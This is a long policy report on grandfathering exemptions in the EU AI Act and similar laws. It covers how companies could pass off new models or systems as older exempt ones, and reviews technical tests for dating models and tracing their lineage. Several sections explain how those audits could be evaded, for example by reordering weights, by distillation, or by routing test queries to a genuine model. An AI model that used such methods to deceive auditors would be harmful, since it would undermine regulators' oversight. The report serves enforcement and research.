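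CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave the project support or input, and they would benefit from a narrower definition. But the concern is reasonable, and there is some evidence of a similar effect at American coal plants. When the government enforced its rules on modified plants more strictly, owners cut investment in the plants most likely to lose their exemption.

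The size of this problem depends on how regulators treat changes that make a system safer. Under the Blue Guide, a software update can count as maintenance if it does not affect compliance. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, focuses on whether an update creates new or greater risks. If regulators applied that test here, the company could correct the bias and keep its exemption, as long as the correction created no such risks. It would have to test the retrained model for them, because a correction that helps older applicants could make the scores less accurate for another group.

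A narrow definition also has a drawback, since a company could describe a major redesign as a series of safety improvements. The Commission is preparing further guidelines. Until it publishes them, cautious companies may put off useful changes, and less cautious ones may make large changes without reassessing their systems.

### Who has to prove the date and the unchanged design?

Neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 specifies who has the burden of proof. In the glider tax case, an American appeals court required the seller to prove that each old truck qualified. A European court might likewise expect a company that claims an exemption to prove that it qualifies, but an authority that wants to impose a fine may have to prove that the company broke the law.

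Authorities do have strong powers to investigate. The EU's AI Office supervises many of the AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, order it to keep documents and explain how a system works, and fine it for giving misleading information. National authorities are responsible for most other high-risk systems.

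These powers are of limited use if nobody recorded the design at the cut-off date. Older systems are exempt from the duty to write detailed technical documentation. Software companies usually keep a history of changes to their code, but they control that history and could alter it. A copy held by a customer would be better evidence, but customers have no copy if the software runs only on the supplier's servers.

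The date of the first sale is easier to document, but it is also tempting to falsify. A refrigerant launderer needs a false history for each shipment, while an AI company could try to exempt unlimited sales with one backdated contract from a cooperative customer. It could also sell a redesigned system under an exempt system's name.

Inspectors will have no register of exempt systems to help them detect either fraud. The Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but this duty does not cover systems that are exempt because of their age, and the 2026 amendment to Article 111(2) did not extend it to them. By contrast, a provider that decides its system is not high-risk despite having a listed use must still register it, although EDRi points out that the 2026 regulation reduced the information the provider has to publish.

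No case of abuse has been documented. Vranken said companies "might" rush systems to market, and the published criticism gives no example of a company that did so to gain the exemption. For the listed uses, companies cannot yet pass off new systems as exempt, because any system they lawfully launch before 2 December 2027 is exempt. The same applies to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. For now, the risk of fraud is inferred from the wording of the law and from experience with other goods.

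## Legal texts: exemptions for AI models already released

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, separately from the high-risk systems that companies build on them. A high-risk system already on the market may stay exempt indefinitely, but under Article 111(3), providers of general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have only until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, how much the exemption covers depends on how much new development a company can release under an older model's release date.

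### What the extra time is worth

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

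For newer models these duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. The two extra years therefore protect a provider from fines for only one year. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Part of the exemption continues after the 2027 deadline. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require providers to retrain older models where they cannot undo their past actions. Providers may also leave gaps in the training summary if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must disclose and justify each gap.

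As with high-risk systems, only supply on the EU market counts. A provider can supply a model by offering it for download, running it behind a chatbot or selling access through a programming interface. Internal use also counts as supply if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

The 2026 amendment left this clause unchanged but added a much shorter exemption, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows. The new exemption gave systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's rules on marking their output as artificial, if they were on the market before 2 August 2026.

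### When is an updated model still the same model?

Providers update their models often, so the Commission had to decide when an update becomes a new model. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it acquires general abilities from a large amount of data. The lifecycle includes any later development by the provider or on its behalf, even after release. The extra time covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

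Under this definition, the provider of a model released after the cut-off date has to keep its documentation and risk assessments current through every update. But the definition eases the rules for older models, because each update also gets the extra time.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For ordinary models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the company must document its changes and its new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also meet the extra duties for that class.

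If an outsider neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For most large models, these fallback thresholds are much lower than a third of the real figure, so an outsider usually benefits from finding it out.

The guidelines are not binding, and law firms interpret them with different degrees of confidence. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that later development by the original provider never creates a new model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* finds only that the guidelines support an argument for keeping the extra time after an update.

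### A worked example

Suppose a company released a model in May 2025 after training it with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In March 2026 the company trains the model further with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new version is much better at programming. The upgrade took half as much computing power as the original training, which is more than one third (2 × 10²⁴ FLOP). But it counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the company has until August 2027 to comply.

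Now suppose the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and an outsider carried out the same upgrade. The outsider would have passed the threshold of 2 × 10²⁴, so it would have a provider's duties for the upgrade as soon as it placed the new version on the market. The two upgraded models would be identical but have different deadlines because different companies upgraded them.

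Finally, if the company carries out a new pre-training run and sells the result under the old name, it is still a new model and gets no extra time.

An earlier draft would have treated the company's own upgrade differently. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) applied a one-third test to original providers as well as to outsiders, but it set the threshold at a third of the computing power that makes a model count as general-purpose, which the draft put at 10²² FLOP. An upgrade of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, one two-thousandth of the original training in this example, would have been enough to create a distinct model.

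| What happens after the cut-off date | Final guidelines | April 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| The company upgrades its model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Keeps the extra time | Distinct model, no extra time |
| An outsider makes the same upgrade | Outsider has duties for the upgrade at once | Outsider has duties for the upgrade at once |
| An outsider makes a small change with 10²² FLOP | Outsider has no provider duties | Outsider has duties for the change at once |
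| The company sells a new pre-training run under the old name | New model, no extra time | New model, no extra time |

The draft set a separate threshold of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the additional duties on models with systemic risk. The final guidelines kept a one-third test only for those who modify another provider's model, and measured it against the compute used to train the original model.

The hardest case falls between an upgrade and a new pre-training run. Suppose the company trains its old weights on a huge amount of new data, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the original compute. The company could call this further development, while a regulator could call it a new pre-training run because it builds general abilities from a large amount of data. The guidelines define a pre-training run as "foundational" but set no minimum size.

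This upgrade would also bring the total to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well into the range where the Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines require a provider to meet the extra duties as soon as its model enters that class. But they also give older models extra time throughout their lives, and do not explain which rule prevails when an upgrade moves an older model into the class.

### Should an update share the old model's date?

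Before the Commission published its guidelines, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) for a simpler and more generous rule. Every modified version of an older model would share that model's extra time to comply, no matter who made the changes or how large they were. In the worked example, the outsider's upgrade would also have until August 2027, and only the new pre-training run would have to comply at once.

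The firm's main argument was legal certainty. It thought it would be "farcical" for a minor change to create duties when the original model had none, and it expected any line between minor and major changes to be arbitrary. It also pointed out that a small company might have to describe its changes to a model whose provider had not yet documented the design. Although the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, private parties might sue the small company while the original provider was still protected.

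The final guidelines answer the first objection fairly well. A retailer that adapts a large model to answer its customers' questions will use far less than a third of the original computing power, and the Commission expects few companies to pass the threshold for now. The objection about missing documents is stronger. An outsider that makes a major upgrade can describe its own training data, but may be unable to explain how the upgrade changed a design that nobody has documented.

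One argument against the proposal is that a model's risks depend on its current capabilities, which a large upgrade can change greatly. The Commission reasons this way about modifications by outsiders. It expects those above the threshold to change the model significantly and, where the original poses systemic risk, to change that risk in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. If all modified versions kept the original model's date, a company could take an exempt model from early 2025, modify it using several times the original computing power, and release the result in 2026 with no new duties for another year.

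The same argument counts against the Commission's own rule for original providers. A provider knows more about its model than an outsider does and can probably foresee the effects of an upgrade better. That is a reason to let it extend an existing risk assessment instead of starting again, but a weak reason to give it more time if the model is exempt and the provider has never had to assess its risks.

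The draft's test would have solved this, but its threshold of one two-thousandth of the original training would also have caught many routine updates. Providers might then have put off useful corrections, as critics fear suppliers of exempt high-risk systems will. As a middle course, the Commission could have applied the final version of the one-third test to everyone. The company's upgrade in the example would then have lost the extra time, but ordinary maintenance would not have.

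Even then, computing power would be an imperfect measure of change. A developer can improve an old model with little computing power by training it on answers from a much stronger one (distillation). The guidelines let the developer leave out the computing power used to train the stronger model. They also accept an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. An outsider whose upgrade really took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore honestly report 1.95 × 10²⁴ and stay below the threshold in the example.

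### Does the 2027 deadline limit the damage?

The deadline makes this exemption much less dangerous than the one for high-risk systems. A company that keeps upgrading an older model until August 2027 must then bring the current version into compliance, including any late additions. The gain from stretching the exemption therefore shrinks every month, unlike the value of a refrigerant dealer's exempt stock, which rises as the stock runs out. By December 2026, fewer than eight months remained.

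But AI companies replace their models quickly, so two years can cover most of a model's commercial life. OpenAI, for example, placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market in December 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A provider that retires an exempt model before August 2027 may never have to document it.

A provider can extend the exemption only by building on a pre-training run from before the cut-off date, while its rivals can start again with better methods and more data. This competition limits the benefit of extending the exemption, which is greatest for a provider whose old model still responds well to further training.

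OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off date, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). Launching a week earlier would have given it two more years, so the timing suggests that OpenAI did not value the extra time much. This is weak evidence, because the model may not have been ready and the company knew that fines were still a year away.

### What a false claim would look like

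The guidelines let a provider keep the extra time when it upgrades its own older model, so the provider doesn't need to make a false claim. This is closer to life extension than to laundering, which would require the provider to disguise a new model, for example by describing a new pre-training run as further work on an old one.

A company could also give a false release date. Backdating a public launch would be nearly impossible, because customers and journalists would remember the real date. Internal use is easier to invent. A company could release a model in 2026 and claim that the model had quietly been running part of a service for its customers since July 2025. Usually only the company's own records would show whether this was true.

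A third method would exploit the difference in how the rules treat outsiders and the original provider. Work that someone does on the original provider's behalf counts as part of the old model's lifecycle, so an outsider planning a large upgrade could contract to do the work for the provider. This would appear to be lawful if the provider really commissioned and released the upgrade, but it would be laundering if the contract only disguised the outsider's own product. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important sign of who is making a change.

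The AI Office can demand information from providers and evaluate their models. A large pre-training run takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so it should leave bills and computer logs. Technical comparisons of two models may also help show whether one came from the other. But the Office first has to know that a provider is relying on the exemption.

The training summaries help with newer models. Their template has fields for the date the model entered the EU market and for any earlier model it depends on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for GPT-5.5 and its summary for GPT-6 Astra contain the same statement. OpenAI thereby gives up any claim to an older date for the three models, and investigators could check the statements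 later.

A provider that relies on the extra time does not have to publish a summary until August 2027. Until it does, outsiders see only that the summary is missing and have no public statement to check. AIAL, which tracks the summaries in its research project *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 and listed 46 models that it thought needed one but had none. Its earlier count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), left out models for which enforcement starts in 2027.

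Claude Opus 4.1, one of the 46 models, shows why a missing summary is hard to interpret. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off date and about eleven weeks after Claude Opus 4. The guidelines would give Anthropic until August 2027 if Opus 4.1 was a further development of Opus 4, but the summary is overdue if the model came from a new pre-training run. AIAL's list is not evidence that anyone has misused the exemption, because AIAL does not give reasons for the missing summaries and a provider may just be late.

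In early 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

### American laws that put duties on the developer

Two American states reduce the problem by regulating the company more than the individual model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a safety framework that applies to its frontier models, including those it released before the law took effect. A developer therefore gains little by giving a new model an old date.

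A model's age still matters for one duty: a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. An older model therefore needs no report until it changes substantially, and the law does not define how much change counts as substantial. But unlike EU law, it gives the original provider no special protection. Compute from the provider's later fine-tuning and other material modifications also counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so upgrades can turn a smaller model into a frontier model.

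New York's RAISE Act also puts its duties on developers. From 1 January 2027, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The reporting duty is especially hard to escape by giving a model a false release date, because it covers incidents with old and new models alike.

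California has also tried a much earlier cut-off date. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data for generative AI systems released since January 2022. The law took effect in January 2026, so it covers systems released up to four years earlier. A developer could escape it only by passing off a current system as one released before 2022, which would be implausible for almost any popular chatbot.

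A law that covers AI models already released can face a legal challenge. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the AI company xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling speech. A developer that chose its training data years before the law existed could not have planned for disclosure. Lawmakers often accept this kind of reliance argument when they exempt existing things.

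### Can publishing a model create an exemption?

Export controls tend to exempt published technology, because a government cannot usefully stop a company from exporting something that anyone can already download. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

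Under a rule like this, the exemption has no cut-off date, so a company could free its model from control at any time by publishing the weights. Doing so could even exempt competitors' weaker closed models. Neither exemption would require a false claim. The main restraint is commercial, because a company that publishes its weights can no longer charge for exclusive access to them.

China may introduce a similar exemption. In July 2026 regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on how to limit transfers of advanced AI technology abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). In October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

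Given the simplified licences, the timing of publication would probably matter more in China than under the American rule. A company that publishes a model before the final list takes effect might need no licence, while one that publishes a similar model afterwards might need a simplified one. That would give companies a reason to publish early, much as dealers stockpile goods before a ban. However, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, so the government may learn of some early releases.

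Publishing a model can bring two separate benefits in the EU. Uploading it to a public repository before 2 August 2025 counted as placing it on the market, which gave the provider extra time to comply. Publishing it under a free and open-source licence, at any date, exempts the provider from some documentation duties if the model does not pose systemic risk, but the provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

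A company could try to misuse an exemption for public technology by publishing a modest model, training it much further in private, and exporting the improved version as the published one. But an inspector who obtained the exported file could compare it with the published weights and see that they differ. The same comparison would not settle a claim under Article 111(3), because an older model can keep its extra time to comply even if its weights change completely.

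## Experiments: can a new AI model be told from an old one?

A model's weights carry no date, because a new copy is identical to the original and a file's timestamp is easy to change. To check a claim about a model's age, an inspector has to compare the model with something else, such as an older copy, a record of its training or events with known dates.

Researchers have tested all three kinds of comparison, but mostly to help developers catch people who copy their models, or to help customers catch online services that substitute cheaper models. Someone who copies a model tries to hide its link to an older one, whereas a company passing off a new model as exempt would invent such a link. Few experiments have tested for invented links.

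### Hashes: is this the same file?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. The chance of a different file matching it by accident is small enough to ignore, and nobody knows a practical way to make one that does. A developer could give a regulator the fingerprint of a model's weights before the cut-off date and keep the weights secret. If an inspector later finds a file with that fingerprint, an identical file existed on the day the regulator received the fingerprint.

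A developer cannot submit the hash of a model it has not trained yet, so it cannot inflate its exempt stock as a refrigerant dealer can by declaring cylinders that do not exist. But it could submit the hashes of a hundred experimental models that it never released. Those hashes would show only that the files existed, and the EU exemptions depend on whether the model or system was on the market.

Any change to a model's file produces a completely different hash, whether someone alters one weight in a billion or retrains the whole model. Even quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory and may barely affect the model's answers, changes the hash. A mismatch therefore does not show how large the change was, which limits the use of hashes for the EU exemptions, since these allow some changes.

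Customers of an online service never see the model file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes secure hardware that computes the SHA-256 fingerprint of the loaded weights and signs it, together with a value that the person checking supplies. A second signed statement ties the model to a particular input and output. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains a mathematical alternative, in which the provider publishes a "commitment", a sealed value that it cannot later match to a different model. The provider then proves, without revealing the weights, that its answers came from the committed model. Both methods need the provider's cooperation.

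### Comparing two sets of weights

A language model has layers of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The developer sets these weights at random before training, so the twelfth unit in one model does not correspond to the twelfth unit in another model trained separately. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, changes the weights but normally keeps the units in the same order.

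In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models are related. They match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the positions agree. If the models started from separate random weights, the matches fall in a random order. This lets the researchers calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this closely by chance.

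Researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. It found no link between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

One of the related models was descended from Llama 2 and had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's training. For a model of a given size, the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this modification would probably exceed the EU's one-third threshold for outsiders. The test still linked the two models, as it did when the fine-tuning was much lighter. It can therefore show that one model descends from another, but not whether the later changes were large.

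The test is well suited to detecting one kind of laundering, in which a company describes a new pre-training run as further work on an old model. If the new run started from fresh random weights, the test should find no link, even if the company distilled the new model from the old one's answers, because Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent. If the company started from the old weights, the test would find a link however long the further training lasted.

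The simplest version of the test is easy to defeat, since anyone can reorder a model's hidden units without changing its answers. A more robust version compares two sets of weights in each layer that have to be reordered together. It still found the link after the team retrained individual layers from scratch, but it does not give exact p-values.

Someone trying to pass off a new model as an old one could reorder the new model's units to line up with the old model's, and the simplest version of the test would then report a false link. The robust version should resist this because reordering moves both sets of weights together, but the team tested only attempts to hide a link, not to forge one. Someone might also copy a few layers from the old model. The test can compare models layer by layer, so an inspector could see that only those layers matched.

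Other methods give a similarity score. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), altered versions of GPT-2, a small older model, scored as follows against the original, where 1 is the closest match:

| Change | Versions tested | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quantization | 6 | 0.999 |
| Merging in a small add-on set of trained weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuning on the data once | 3 | 0.980 |
| Deleting 30–70% of the weights | 9 | 0.937 |

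Deleting weights takes little computing power but lowered the score more than fine-tuning did, so the score cannot measure how much later training a model has had. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) attempts a finer distinction, between models from the same series and models built on the same base.

All these tests need both sets of weights. If the old model was never public, the developer has to supply it and could supply a doctored copy unless the inspector has a hash of the original from before the cut-off date. A link between two models also does not show which came first, or whether both descend from a third.

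### Comparing answers

An inspector without the suspect model's weights can compare its answers with the older model's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give models the same short random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. They conclude that the suspect descends from the older model if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any of a group of unrelated "control" models.

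On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. The researchers warn that it could miss a heavily modified model. With more prompts, the test found more real links but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, 55% of the reported links were real in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other.

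*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a model descends from an older one by using multiple-choice questions that the older model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. As with copying in an exam, shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers. In one illustration, a fine-tuned descendant gave the older model's answer to 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

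Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones. Four earlier tests detected only 7% to 19% at the same error rate. The earlier tests did little better than chance when one model received plain text and the other a chat template, which explains part of the gap. When every model received plain text, the test by Nikolić and colleagues ranked pairs slightly more accurately overall than Stemma did, but Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% error rate.

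Stemma's benchmark counts distilled models as related, so a company could train a new model from scratch on an old model's answers and pass this test, even though comparing the weights would show no link. The company could also teach the new model the old one's typical mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin took most of their questions from one public set, and warn that someone could change a model's answers to such questions to hide a link. The same method might also create a false link. They advise against basing enforcement on the scores alone.

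A third test uses the developer's records of the order in which a model was trained on its data. Models tend to retain recent examples better than early ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measured the probability a suspect model assigned to each training example and compared these probabilities with the recorded order. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of a result as strong as theirs without a real link to the developer's model was at most about one in 100 million.

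The method also exposed an error in the documentation of one of the public Pythia models. The developer had described the model as trained on data without duplicates, but its pattern of memorization matched the training order of the version with duplicates. An inspector could use the same method to check whether a developer's training records belong to the model it is selling. This works only if the developer fixed the order in advance. Otherwise it could measure which examples the new model has memorized best and write a false record with those examples last.

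### Which model is behind an online service?

A company could keep a genuine old model to show inspectors while serving customers a new one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use a statistical test to check whether a service's answers come from the same distribution as the named model's. The test needs many answers from both.

Later work found serious weaknesses in this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it did no better than chance when a provider substituted another model for just 20% of requests. Differences in the software that runs a model could produce a false result. A provider could also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to resist this.

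*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The study used LLMmap, which compares a service's answers with a library of answers from known models. Of 24 model offerings from three services, 11 failed this comparison. Two of the services appeared to supply a new model under an old name, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who had asked for Gemini 2.0 Flash. There is no sign that an exemption was the reason.

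The team then set up three honest services and three dishonest ones to measure error rates. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services as dishonest in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. LLMmap does not need the weights, so it can work on closed models, but somebody must have recorded the old model's answers while it was still available.

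The most recent test, from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, scores each answer by how surprising the named model would find it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

It first adjusts for the "temperature" setting, which controls how varied a model's answers are. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the limit is seven out of 200.

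On 26 services that the team considered honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. The test caught it 33–42% of the time when answers were short. With long answers, it caught one provider's copy 69% of the time but never caught the copy on the developer's own platform.

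That result is discouraging for exemptions, where the most likely substitute for an old model is its close successor. Someone passing off a new model as an old one would probably replace every answer, but Mei and colleagues tested replacing only up to 25% of them. Full replacement gives the test more answers from the substitute to detect, though the temperature adjustment might hide some of the difference. The test also requires the weights of the model that the provider claims to be running. Honest changes can trigger it too, and it usually flagged a service that adds its own hidden instructions to each request.

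### Checking how a model was trained

An inspector needs a model's training history to learn how much a developer has changed the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a "training transcript" containing the training settings, the data in order and copies of the weights saved during training. An inspector could repeat the training and see whether it produced the same model, but this would take as much computing power as the original run.

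In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a check that takes less computation. They proposed "proof of training data", any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on the way a model temporarily memorizes its most recent training examples unusually well, which should be detectable in the copies saved during training.

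*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this check does not reliably detect extra data that the developer left out of the record. The paper's own system fingerprints the weights at every training step and repeats a random sample of the steps. If it repeats 1% of steps and recognises every false step it repeats, the chance of missing all k false steps is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 false steps and 0.7% for 500.

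In the main tests, the system increased training time by at most 19%. The researchers also tried to change a finished model's answers without changing its fingerprint, and could not make a meaningful change undetected. But they tested models of up to about 2 billion parameters (individual weights), far smaller than leading models. The system also has to run during training, so a developer cannot use it to produce a record for a model that is already finished.

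Without such a record, the amount of later computing power is a matter of bookkeeping. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses these standard approximations, where N is the number of parameters in use and T the number of tokens:

- Fine-tuning takes about 6NT operations.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at tasks, takes about 8NT, or 10NT if the developer also runs a second model for comparison.

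Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An inspector can find the number of parameters from the weights, but the number of fine-tuning tokens appears only in the developer's logs.

Chip-hours are another possible source. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 hours of pre-training on Nvidia A100 chips at an average of 21% of their maximum speed, which comes to about 5.5 × 10²² operations. Someone who knew only the hours and assumed the run's highest rate, 31%, would get about 8.2 × 10²². *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would attach a verifiable receipt to each result, so that an inspector could add up all the computation used to produce a set of weights. This would not help with models trained on today's chips.

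### Dating a model by what it knows

A model that can give the result of an election in November 2025 must have received some training after the election. The inspector has to turn off web search and remove any hidden instructions that supply recent news, and should ask about several events that were too unpredictable to guess. A failure to answer is much weaker evidence that a model is old, because a developer can train a model in 2026 on data from 2024.

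Asking a model for its knowledge cut-off date does not work well. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared models' answers with the dates their developers stated and the dates at which the models' knowledge appeared to fall off.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Dates detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | None given | October 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
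| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None given | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | None given | October 2023 | July 2024 |

DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, less than three weeks after the EU's cut-off date for general-purpose models. By the benchmark's estimate, V3.1's knowledge ended more than a year earlier, in the same month as V3-0324's. An inspector who tested only the models' knowledge could not have told the two versions apart, or known that V3.1 came out after the EU's cut-off date.

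A single model can also have several cutoff dates for its knowledge. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and Weller, 2024) tested models on different versions of the same sources and found that their knowledge often ended at a very different date from the one the developer reported. One reason was that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material.

A developer can add news from 2026 to a model from early 2025 with a small amount of fine-tuning. A tester could then correctly infer from the model's knowledge that some training took place in 2026, but not whether it was a minor update or a new pre-training run. The EU guidelines treat the two differently.

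### What an inspector can check today

| Claim | Evidence needed | Reliability | Does it depend on the developer's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical file existed before the cut-off date | The file and a hash lodged before that date | Almost certain | No, if someone else holds the hash |
| The model descends from a known older one | Both sets of weights, or the older model and answers from the newer one | High with weights, lower with answers, and largely untested against forgery | Only if the older model was never public |
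| Some training took place after a given date | Questions about later events | Good if the model knows the answers, weak if it does not | No |
| Later training used a certain amount of computing power | Token counts, chip-hours or a record made during training | Only as good as the records | Yes |

These checks would work best against a company that presented a new pre-training run as an update to a published model from May 2025, because the inspector could download the original and compare the weights. If a company claimed that an unpublished model had been running in its service since July 2025, a hash could show that the file existed then, but only usage records could show that anyone had used it. In both cases, the inspector would also have to confirm that the file the company handed over was the one its customers were using.

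## Before and after rule changes: what narrows the channel, and how AI rules could use it

### How the United States tightened its exemption for used refrigerants

The United States has revised its rules on importing used CFCs several times, so its records are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of a tighter exemption. In 1994 an importer could avoid the quota just by declaring a shipment used. EPA was soon investigating many cases of suspected fraud, and in May 1995 it began requiring a petition for each shipment.

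The importer had to name the exporter, the intended use and the facility the gas came from, and describe the gas's previous use "when possible". The petition had to reach EPA 15 working days before the ship left the foreign port. EPA had planned to count the days back from the ship's arrival, but a refusal could then have left the cargo stranded. Customs already sent the agency a monthly list of importers, so officials could check it for any that had never filed a petition.

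In August 1998 EPA published stricter requirements, including the definition of a source facility, but it withdrew them before they took effect because companies objected to some of the details. The version that EPA (2002) adopted took effect on 30 January 2003. Petitions that EPA did not answer in time therefore continued to receive automatic approval for more than four years after the 1998 publication.

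| | From May 1995 | From January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for EPA to review a petition | 15 working days | 40 working days |
| If EPA does not reply in time | The importer may go ahead | The importer must wait |
| Largest shipment that needs no petition | 150 pounds | 5 pounds |
| Evidence of previous use | The source facility, and a description of the use when possible | Also the make and model of each machine, all later owners and an export licence |

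EPA can use the make and model to look up how much gas a machine holds. The agency had received many petitions to import tens of tonnes from equipment that would not normally have yielded so much in ten years, even if it leaked badly. This accounting check on a single machine is the best evidence that petitions exposed false claims, although a careless importer could also get the quantity wrong.

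EPA gave up a useful safeguard. Its 1998 version of the rule counted gas as used only if it had spent at least 24 months in a machine. Companies objected that owners seldom keep records for that long, so EPA accepted a best estimate of when the gas went in instead. According to the broker in Singapore, traders passed new CFCs briefly through South African mining equipment. The 24-month test would have excluded those CFCs unless the traders had also forged the date.

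The agency also dropped a proposal to refuse imports when American stocks could meet demand, partly because it would have required market analysis. It abandoned another proposal that would have let it refuse anyone who had ever been willing to give false information about the trade. Competitors could have exploited that power by making malicious reports.

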